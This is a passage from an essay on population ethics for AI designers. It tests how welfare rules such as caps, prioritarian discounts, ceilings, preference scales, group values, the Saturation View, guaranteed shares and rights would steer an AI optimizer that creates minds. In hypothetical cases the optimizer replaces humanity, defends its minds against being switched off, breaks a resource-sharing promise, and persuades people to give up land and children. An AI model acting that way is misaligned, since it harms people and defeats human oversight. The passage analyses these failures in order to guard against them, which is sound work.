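Giants score lowest without a cap, by a factor of about a hundred, but highest with a cap of 100, where they score 95 and middling minds score 33. The discount cuts the giants' lead over middling minds from 40 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but an optimizer picks the highest score however small the lead. A hundred middling minds use only 1% of the resources, and the cap rules out using the rest to create more minds. By same-number dominance, the same problem arises under any discount that always counts more welfare as better.

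The discount does matter if the resources have another use. Suppose the cap applies only to new minds, and 100 units of resources could raise an existing person's welfare from level 10 to level 12. Turning one middling mind into a giant takes 9,900 more units of resources, which could help 99 people instead. On the total view, the giant gains 1,950 units of welfare and the 99 people gain 198 between them, so the optimizer builds the giant. With the discount, the giant adds about 0.62 to the total and the 99 people add about 1.6, so the optimizer helps the people.

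Limiting how much each being counts also helps under increasing returns, where a cap on numbers can't. If a mind with r units of resources has welfare r¹·⁵, a welfare maximizer gives all million units to one mind. With the discount, it builds about 74,000 minds at welfare level 50, because making them larger would add less than starting new ones. If the designers then cap the population at 100, each mind gets 10,000 units and reaches level 1 million, so the cap brings back the very large minds that the discount had prevented.

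Designers could instead drop the cap and use a critical level to discourage tiny minds. Stroppa points out that Asymptotic Prioritarianism combined with a critical level avoids both the Monstrous and the Repugnant Conclusion. If the critical level is 10, each life is worth g(w) − g(10). Under increasing returns, the optimizer builds about 51,000 minds at level 87. With the square-root curve, it builds about 2,900 at level 19. In both cases, more resources lead to more minds of the same size.

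This is the most promising combination so far, but it wouldn't protect elections or a basic income, because the population would still grow with the hardware. Thornley also argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that critical-level views, including prioritarian versions, can't avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions. For example, with a critical level of 10, adding one life of suffering can be better than adding enough lives at level 9.

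Stroppa's other suggestion is to combine the discount with a compromise between the total and average views, such as the soft cap n/(n + M). The score is then n/(n + M) multiplied by the average of g(w). With the square-root curve, the best number of beings is

n = M × (1 + w/50),

where w is the welfare each of them ends up with. Suppose M is 10 billion. When there are enough resources for each being to reach level 100, the best number is 30 billion. When there are 700 times as many resources, it is 210 billion, each at level 1,000. Without the discount, the optimizer would have kept the population at 10 billion and raised each being to about level 4,600. Minds still grow as resources do, but much more slowly.

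All of these limits also assume that a giant can't gain weight by splitting into several minds.

### Ceilings and thresholds

Under a flat ceiling, welfare above a certain level doesn't count. Suppose only the first 50 units of each being's welfare count and the population is capped at 100. Then 100 middling minds and 100 giants both total 5,000 units, so the optimizer has no reason to prefer giants and can leave 99% of its resources unused.

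The natural ceiling is the best level humans can reach. Hong finds that this ceiling still favours replacing humanity, since ten digital minds at that level are better than one human. A cap on population size would prevent ten-for-one replacement, but one-for-one replacement would still raise the total because few actual people live at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 and eight billion people have an average level of 60, replacing them all with beings at the ceiling raises the total from 480 billion to 800 billion. Helping the existing people reach 100 would raise it just as much, but the optimizer would do that only if it were at least as easy as replacing them.

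An optimizer that has brought everyone to the ceiling can still raise its expected score by making that outcome more certain. It could use the spare hardware for backup copies, extra power supplies and defences against anyone who might switch the minds off. It could also make the minds bigger in case it has overestimated their welfare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each design has only half the welfare the optimizer expects. A hundred middling minds then have an expected score of 4,750, because some may be at level 25. A hundred giants still score 5,000, because even half their expected welfare is far above the ceiling. A flat ceiling may still lead to giants when the optimizer is unsure how to measure welfare.

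A ceiling also implies that making someone above it better off, without making anyone worse off, isn't an improvement. This violates what Thornley calls the Principle of Personal Good, under which a population is better if it is better for some of its members and worse for none. Designers could repair this by letting welfare above the ceiling break ties. But middling minds and giants are tied in the example, so the tie-breaker would select the giants again.

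Sufficientarianism, the view that what matters most is whether people have enough, uses a threshold differently. One version counts the people who have enough, so, as Stroppa notes, any two such people are better than any Monster. Stroppa criticizes another version, which gives benefits below the threshold absolute priority over benefits above it. If the threshold is 50, a tiny gain for someone at 49.9 matters more than any gain for someone at 50.1. Hardly anyone can believe that two people with such similar lives should have such different claims, and nobody has found a natural place for the threshold.

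Counting how many people reach level 50 has another unpleasant result when resources are limited. Someone at level 5 and someone at level 49 both count for nothing. If the optimizer doesn't have enough to bring the first person up to 50, it can take everything that person has and use it to raise the second to 50.

### Putting preferences on one scale

If welfare is getting what one wants, a being with much stronger preferences than anyone else could be a utility monster. As the tea and coffee example showed, a being's choices determine the ratios between the strengths of its preferences, but not their overall strength. A designer can therefore choose a scale that gives everyone's preferences the same overall strength.

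Relative utilitarianism gives each being's worst option a score of 0 and its best a score of 1, then adds up the scores. Suppose a monster wants everything that ten people own, and the only options are to give it all to the monster or let the people keep it. Giving it to the monster scores 1 and letting the people keep it scores 10, however intensely the monster wants it.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive this rule by relaxing the conditions of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences meets a short list of seemingly reasonable conditions. Peitler and Schlag keep stronger versions of most of them but relax two that limit what information the method can use. Relaxing one leads to a scale that runs from the worst to the best option available, and relaxing the other leads to one that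 covers every possible option.

The choice of scale can determine whether someone lives or dies. In an example from Pearce, four kindergarten children can have 1,001 toys each while a fifth dies of an illness, or 1,000 toys each while the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two options, the extra toy is worth a full point to each of the four children and the cure is worth one point to the fifth, so the cure loses by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers options in which each of the other four might die, an extra toy is worth only a tiny fraction of a point to each of them, and the cure wins.

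These rules take a society's members as given. If a designer extends them to minds that an AI system can create, they favor creating minds that are sure to get their best option. With 100 places, the system could create 100 minds that each want someone to press a red button at least once, then press it, for the maximum total score of 100. Shulman and Bostrom's other example, a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist, would score 1 only if the scale includes possibilities with fewer than fourteen stars. If all the available options satisfy a mind equally, relative utilitarianism gives it 0 for every option.

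These methods also ignore emotion and psychological complexity, which Shulman and Bostrom think might matter to the strength of a desire. A digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complex mind if it counts as having a preference about temperature. Shulman and Bostrom add that powerful agents may not agree to a method that gives them the same weight as powerless ones. Basing the weights on bargaining would solve this problem and prevent super-beneficiaries from gaining more than their power could secure, but it comes close to accepting that might makes right.

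*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) raises a different problem. Suppose Ann slightly prefers that a benefit go to Bob rather than to Carl. If she also cares a great deal about her own life, this preference takes up a tiny part of her scale. If she cares about little else, it takes up most of it. So society's choice between Bob and Carl can depend on how much Ann cares about other people compared with her own life.

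Scoring from 0 to 1 also gives too much influence to all-or-nothing preferences, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Their example concerns moral theories, which raise the same problem of scale as people's preferences. Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

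Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize variance, which measures how widely a being's scores spread around their average. They calculate it over the options a decision-maker might face, weighting each by how likely it seemed before any evidence came in. This reduces the influence of a being that scores half its options at the top of its scale and half at the bottom.

But equalizing variance would give an optimizer that designs minds a new way to create utility monsters. Suppose a mind cares about only one outcome, which initially had probability p. Giving this mind the same variance as everyone else requires setting the gap between its best and worst scores to 1/√(p(1 − p)) standard deviations. That is 2 if p is one half, but about 1,000 if p is one in a million. The optimizer could create a mind that cares only about a one-in-a-million outcome, bring that outcome about, and get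 500 times as much credit as it would for satisfying a mind with an even chance of getting its wish. Equalizing variance may therefore be fair to people who already have their preferences, but an optimizer that can choose preferences could exploit it.

The table compares the rules, assuming a hard cap on numbers unless it says otherwise.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
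| Ordinary prioritarianism | Monsters that are only moderately better off than everyone else | The Monstrous Conclusion, and giants under the cap |
| Asymptotic Prioritarianism | The Monstrous Conclusion | Giants under the cap, and a worse Repugnant Conclusion without one |
| Asymptotic Prioritarianism with a critical level and no cap | Both conclusions, with both giants and tiny minds | Unlimited numbers, and sadistic conclusions |
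| Pivato's rank-dependent limits | Any fixed number of beings outweighing all larger populations | Giants under the cap, and dependence on distant lives |
| Flat ceiling | Giants, if the optimizer is certain about welfare | Replacing people, and giants as insurance |
| Counting those who have enough | The Monstrous Conclusion | Abandoning people far below the threshold |
| Preferences scored from 0 to 1 | Monsters with very strong preferences | Minds that are easy to satisfy, and all-or-nothing preferences |
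| Preferences with equal variance | Too much weight for all-or-nothing preferences | Minds designed to want one unlikely thing |

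## Would valuing groups, variety or guaranteed shares do better?

Discounting the welfare of the well off doesn't stop an optimizer from replacing each human with ten super-beneficiaries who are 100 times as well off, as in Hong's example. The principle of Beneficent Replacement holds that this replacement always makes the world better. If the principle is true, a world of 100 humans improves with each replacement, and the last world in the series, with 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans, is the best.

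The total and average views both imply the principle, since each exchange raises total and average welfare. A strict person-affecting view conflicts with it, because nobody in the new world is better off than they would otherwise have been. But Hong argues that the two worlds can't be equally good on such a view either. If they were, making one of the new beings a hundred times happier would make the new world better than the old one, although nobody from the old one had gained anything. The worlds must therefore be incomparable on this view, so it can't imply that a world without humans is worse.

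### Diminishing value for groups

Hong wants a theory on which losing humanity makes the world worse even if nothing but welfare has value. Group Prioritarianism applies the prioritarian discount to the welfare of whole groups:

value = g(W₁) + g(W₂),

where W₁ is the total welfare of humans, W₂ is the total welfare of super-beneficiaries, and g is concave. The more welfare a group already has, the less a further unit adds.

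Hong gives the example of choosing between building a mall and preserving a habitat. The mall would give 1,000 people one unit of welfare each per year, and the habitat would give the last 100 polar bears five units each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would think it worse to lose the bears. They might appeal to the value of biodiversity, but Hong's explanation is that the bears are the worse-off group.

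Suppose super-beneficiaries turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans do. If g is the square root, the best division gives them 1,000 times as many resources as humans, who get about 0.1% of the total. Other choices of g give very different shares.

| Value of a group's welfare W | Human share if the others are 1,000 times as efficient | Human share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
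|---|---|---|
| log W | 50% | 50% |
| W^0.25 | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| W^0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| W^0.75 | One billionth | One trillionth |

If the available resources could support eight billion humans, then in the first column the square root would leave enough for about eight million humans, and W^0.75 would leave enough for eight humans. So the choice of curve matters far more than the decision to value groups.

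The square root stops the exchanges only if the population is large enough. If there are 10,000 humans at the start, each exchange counts as an improvement until about ten remain. If there are only 100, the ideal number of humans is 0.1, so replacing even the last human counts as an improvement.

### Which groups count?

Group Prioritarianism becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and it ranks populations as the total view does if everyone belongs to one group. Both views accept Beneficent Replacement, so Hong needs a way of grouping people that falls somewhere between these extremes.

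Hong suggests, without offering a complete theory of groups, that the relevant features are those that help explain large differences in welfare. Being a super-beneficiary counts, unlike the first letter of a surname. A critic might propose grouping everyone who has exactly as much welfare as Bob. Hong rejects this group because nobody thinks a benefit matters more just because it goes to one of its members.

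This means using judgements about distribution to decide which groups count. Hong compares this to how David Lewis developed his theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis explained counterfactuals by the similarity of possible worlds, and used judgements about counterfactuals to decide which similarities mattered. That may be a reasonable way to develop a theory, but an AI system would need a list of groups before it could calculate anything. Its designers would have to choose the list partly by looking at the results it gives.

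The sum of group values can also reward someone for creating a division. Hong imagines a society that splits into bald and non-bald groups by oppressing bald people slightly. If a group's value is the square root of its welfare, a single group with 1,000 units has a value of 31.6, while two groups with 500 each have a total value of 44.7. Even if oppression reduced the bald group's welfare from 500 units to 100, the total would be 32.4, still higher than for the undivided society.

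To avoid this, Hong makes populations that contain different groups incomparable. On this view, we favour making groups happy but are neutral about creating them. Creating an oppressed group then makes the world neither better nor worse, and we have no reason to create the first super-beneficiaries. A weaker principle could treat the creation of groups as one consideration among several, but then a large enough gain in total welfare might again justify replacing humanity.

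Someone could try to revive the series of exchanges by putting each new being in a new group. Hong replies that this isn't really in our power, because society would have to treat each group in a completely different way. An AI system that designs minds would have more freedom, because it could control how much they differ from each other.

History matters too, because a group's welfare includes that of its past members. Hong sees this as an advantage, since it supports reparations even after an oppressed group has caught up. But super-beneficiaries would start with no history, while humans already have a long one. With the square root and the 1,000-fold difference in efficiency, humans would get nothing until the newcomers had used 1,000 times the resources needed to give humans all the welfare in their history. That might not take long for a civilization spread across the galaxy, but the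 people alive at the time would die.

Another objection concerns a few royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose five royals are at level 100, a billion other people are at level 0.001, and g(W) = W/(W + 1,000). Adding one royal at level 10 raises the score about nine times as much as doubling everyone else's welfare, because g levels off. With the square root, doubling the welfare of a large enough population would always raise the score more.

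Hong considers measuring each group's welfare with Hurka's soft cap, which would stop barely good lives from adding up without limit. Alternatively, Hong suggests accepting the result. Humans are few and privileged compared with insects, so a rule that always favoured the larger group might require us to give insects everything. Group Prioritarianism is meant to protect us both from this and from super-beneficiaries, compared with whom we would be the larger, less privileged group.

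A population cap weakens that protection. Suppose the cap covers humans and digital minds alike, and a giant has 2,000 times a human's welfare. The square root would give humans about one place in 2,001, or about five million places under a cap of ten billion. Under a cap of ten, humans would get none, because ten giants score 141 while nine giants and a human score 135. If the cap covers only digital minds, humans keep a share of the resources, but the optimizer still uses the rest to make giants.

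### The case against endless copies

The Saturation View, which William MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, gives value to variety. In *The Saturation View* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, MacAskill compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, vast numbers of very different individuals all lead very good lives. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but nearly all theories of population imply that Homogeneity is better.

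The argument is that raising everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off individual would be an improvement, because it would benefit some people and harm nobody. The result would have the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so by anonymity the two would be equally good. Homogeneity must therefore be better than the original Variety. By this reasoning, an optimizer that could copy digital minds would repeat whichever life gave the most value for its resources.

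Anonymity is also one of the two conditions for same-number dominance, the result that explains why capped optimizers favour giants under so many rules. The Saturation View rejects anonymity, since it allows two populations with the same welfare levels to differ in value if one contains a wider range of experiences.

The view places every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. An experience's welfare adds to the intensity at its own location and nearby. Value rises with intensity but levels off, so the first joys of a kind add more than later ones. In a slightly simplified form, the formula is

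value = ∫ C(s) × φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) × φ(I⁻(s)) ds,

where s is a location on the map, I⁺(s) is the intensity of good experiences there, and I⁻(s) is the intensity of bad ones. The function φ rises from 0 toward 1, and C(s) is the most value that a location can contribute. The total of C over the whole map is finite, so no world can be infinitely good.

MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine coloured squares. An experience lights its own square and the squares around it. Copies of one excellent experience can light at most six squares, however many copies there are, while a varied world can come close to lighting all nine.

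### Does variety restrain giants?

The answer depends partly on whether the map shows whole lives or separate experiences. Suppose first that it shows whole lives, that different kinds don't overlap, and that a kind with total welfare W adds W/(W + 1,000). The next table applies this to the small, middling and giant minds from the earlier example, with a million units of resources.

| Population | Value if all are the same kind | Value if all are different |
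|---|---|---|
| A million small minds | 1.00 | 999 |
| 10,000 middling minds | 1.00 | 476 |
| 100 giants | 1.00 | 67 |
| 100 middling minds | 0.83 | 4.8 |
| 100 small minds | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Without a cap, a million small minds score highest if they can all be different. If they come in only 100 kinds, their score falls to 91, and 10,000 different medium-sized minds score highest instead. Without a cap, the Saturation View might therefore produce something like a civilization. But with a cap of 100, the optimizer makes 100 different giant minds.

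MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the map, which is how the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. One defence is that we use moral judgement to decide what variety is worth having. Another is that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't exist in barely good forms. In a comment on MacAskill's forum post, Paolo Lammens calls the assumption an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be just as diverse as excellent ones. The optimizer's choice between small and middling minds in the table depends on this assumption.

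If the map shows lives, a single Monster's value stays below 1 however happy it is, so 21 different middling minds are better than any one Monster. But MacAskill prefers a map of experiences, because with a map of lives the view would favour helping people with unusual lives over people with common ones, even if those with common lives were worse off and stood to gain more.

If the map plots experiences, it doesn't matter who has them. A being that had every kind of experience a civilization has, with more welfare from each, would have a life better than the whole civilization. Each experience covers only a small area of the map, but one mind can have any number of different experiences. This version therefore limits the value of a giant that repeats one blissful moment, but not of a giant whose experiences are varied. An optimizer limited to ten minds would choose ones that had as many kinds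 of joy as possible.

Some of those joys might require enormous minds. MacAskill includes complexity among the features that distinguish kinds of experience, and in replies to comments on *The Saturation View* he adds that a future containing only human-inspired lives could miss most of the possible value. An optimizer might therefore create a few enormous minds even without a population cap, to produce kinds of experience that smaller minds can't have.

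A commenter on the forum post argues that the variety of experiences may be unlimited, because computations can always be more complicated. If so, value might keep growing with the number of beings. The formal version prevents this by making the total of C finite, so new kinds must eventually count for less or share locations with old ones. But it doesn't explain how to draw the map, which a designer would need to know.

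A similar problem arises with what a commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls a "master of all trades", someone whose life includes friendship, art, scholarship, athletics and every other major good. Copies of this person may already cover most of the map if it distinguishes only broad kinds of experience. But if the distinctions are very fine, the optimizer will produce variations that hardly anyone cares about.

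Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to having any map of what is worth caring about. It argues that variety creates value through discovery, as people work this out in their own lives. An optimizer that already had a complete map would leave them little to discover.

### Better for whom?

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off, and that the people who lose can't enjoy the variety because they have only their own lives. In the table's example, replacing 100 identical giants at welfare level 2,000 with 100 different ones at level 1,000 raises the score from about 1 to 50.

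MacAskill replies that the value lies in the pattern of the whole world. Anyone who thinks that art or the natural environment has value apart from its effect on welfare already accepts that a world can be better without being better for anyone. MacAskill also compares the world to a single life. Most people wouldn't choose to relive their best moment forever, even if they would never get bored. A later moment might have been better as a repeat of the best one, but judging it on its own misses what makes the whole life good.

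Comparing varied joys with repeated ones makes more sense within one giant's life than across many beings. We can ask whether a thousand different joys are better for someone than one joy repeated a thousand times, because that person experiences them all, but nobody experiences all the joys of a thousand separate people. Lammens also suspects that we find repetition unattractive because we can't imagine never getting bored. If so, we count the boredom against Homogeneity even though the welfare levels already account for it.

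### When suffering becomes cheap

The same levelling off applies to suffering. Suppose a kind of suffering with total intensity W counts for −W/(W + 1,000). The first 1,000 units count for −0.5. If a million units already exist, another 1,000 add only about −0.000001. A single pleasure of a new kind at level 0.01 would count for ten times as much, so adding both the pleasure and the extra suffering would make the world better.

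MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the view's handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. Commenting on the forum post, Tobias Häberli points out that torture is no less bad for the victim if similar torture has happened elsewhere. The victim may never be able to find out whether it has, since the earlier victims could be distant aliens. MacAskill replies that only very similar experiences affect each other, so most of what happened elsewhere makes no difference.

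In the positive version, described by a commenter on Forethought's summary of the view, giving someone the first M&M ever eaten could matter more than giving any number of miserable people a kind of bliss that the world already has enough of.

MacAskill considers letting the badness of suffering add up without limit. But then a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a much larger number of blissful galaxies plus a minuscule chance of enough barely bad lives. Limiting the badness brings back the problem that additional suffering can count for very little, and MacAskill argues that any such limit has a similar result when combined with maximizing expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. With a low enough limit on badness, you should accept a plan that adds one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion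 suffering lives if it is full.

The problem becomes less urgent if value levels off very slowly. MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach half the maximum value. At that rate, the view would discount the suffering of factory-farmed animals only a tiny amount. A reader of MacAskill's responses worries about this discount because so many of these animals have similar pains.

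If value levelled off that slowly, the view would also do almost nothing to restrain colossal minds under a tight cap. The ten in the opening case have only as much welfare as 20,000 human-sized minds, so an optimizer that made ten copies of the best one would lose almost no value. MacAskill accepts that two blissful copies are much better than one. A designer could make the value of good experiences level off early and the disvalue of bad ones level off late, which would restrain copying without making present suffering count for little. But then enough varied suffering would outweigh any possible amount of happiness.

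### Guaranteed shares

Another approach leaves the measure of welfare alone and promises humans a share of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies.

| Policy | Share for super-beneficiaries | Share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think that C might be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger that even 0.01% of it would be a vast fortune. People who disagree about what matters could therefore accept C as a compromise, and anyone unsure which side is right could favour it as a hedge.

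The 90% figure depends on how rich the future is and how much humans would gain from more wealth. Suppose the value of wealth to humanity rises with the logarithm of that wealth, starting from today's level. C is then 90% as good as A if A would make humanity 10⁴⁰ times richer, but only half as good if A would make it 100 million times richer. If the economy didn't grow, 0.01% of it would support only about 800,000 people at today's average standard of living. The guarantee would therefore need a minimum amount as well as a percentage, at least until the economy had grown enormously.

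A population cap can reduce the welfare lost to this compromise. With the three designs and a cap of ten, ten giants use only a tenth of the million units, so humans could have the other 90% without reducing the giants' welfare. If minds can be any size and welfare follows the square-root curve, giving humans 10% of the resources lowers the giants' total by only about 5%. An uncapped optimizer that could keep adding minds of the best size would lose the full 10%. The guarantee would protect the humans, but the optimizer would still use its own share to build giants.

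If the cap covers humans, guaranteeing them resources also isn't enough, because a person with plenty of food still needs one of the permitted places. Reserving 0.01% of the places for humans would protect a million people under a cap of ten billion, but none under a cap of ten.

Agreement of this kind may be important for reaching a good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial agreement about ethics, combined with trade or compromise, as the most likely route. However, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that trade is harder between groups that value each additional unit of resources as much as the one before. Humans and a total-view optimizer can make a good bargain because humans gain relatively little from the last 99.99% of resources, but two optimizers with different ideas of welfare might both want everything.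 One group could also demand a larger share by threatening to create something the other considers terrible.

### Keeping the promise

Suppose the parties agree to C while humans still control the hardware. Later, super-beneficiaries control nearly everything, and an optimizer that follows the total view could increase total welfare by taking the last 0.01%. It has no reason to honour the agreement for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom consider making such an agreement last a harder problem than describing a future that is good for both sides.

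They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the arrangement and will design their successors to do the same. A tight population cap would make this harder. With only ten giants, each might control about a thousand times humanity's resources, and there would be no large population of other minds to restrain a giant that stopped supporting the arrangement.

Designing minds to support human privileges also raises a moral problem. People teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many would object to genetically engineering them to do so. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds differ from children in two ways. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. They might also be able to avoid the inner conflict that engineered loyalty could cause in a human.

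Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether humans deserve special treatment. They note that societies spend a lot to protect some minorities, such as elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But people have used arguments for favouring their own kind to justify oppression and the abuse of animals. An argument based on shared community might not favour humans for long, since an AI system that works with someone every day could be socially closer to them than a stranger on another continent.

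### Rights against taking

Rights offer a different kind of protection if, as Nozick thought, they are side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose an AI system could prevent two thefts by committing one. It should steal if its goal is to minimize rights violations, but it must not if rights are side constraints. A right against being killed or robbed would therefore protect people from a utility monster however much the monster stood to gain.

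Such rights would also stop an optimizer from enforcing a cap by killing. If eight billion people exist and the cap is ten people, applying it to everyone would require nearly all of them to disappear. With side constraints, the designers would have to apply the cap only to new beings or wait for the population to fall naturally.

These rights protect what people already have, whereas a guaranteed share also gives them part of what comes later. Shulman and Bostrom point out that competition from digital minds could push wages down to the cost of running a machine. A person who owned little and lived by working could then starve even if nobody had stolen anything. Digital minds might also have stronger claims to natural resources that nobody owns yet, such as land on Mars, and a right not to be robbed doesn't determine who should get them.

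People who don't yet exist have even less protection. An optimizer could leave every living person alone, build giants on all the new hardware, and wait for humanity to have fewer children and die out. Hong mentions philosophers, including G. A. Cohen and Samuel Scheffler, who offer reasons not to replace valuable things with more valuable ones. Such reasons might count against letting humanity disappear even if nobody violated anyone's rights, but they are harder to state as a rule for a machine.

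An optimizer under side constraints would also look for the best permitted way to get the resources. Most theories of rights let people give away what they own, so it could offer each person a luxurious life in exchange for their land and a promise not to have children. If they refused, it could try to persuade them, much as Yudkowsky's imagined system turned to advertising when its programmers forbade it to force heroin on people. The designers would then have to decide which kinds of persuasion invalidate consent, and whether one generation may give up resources the next would need.
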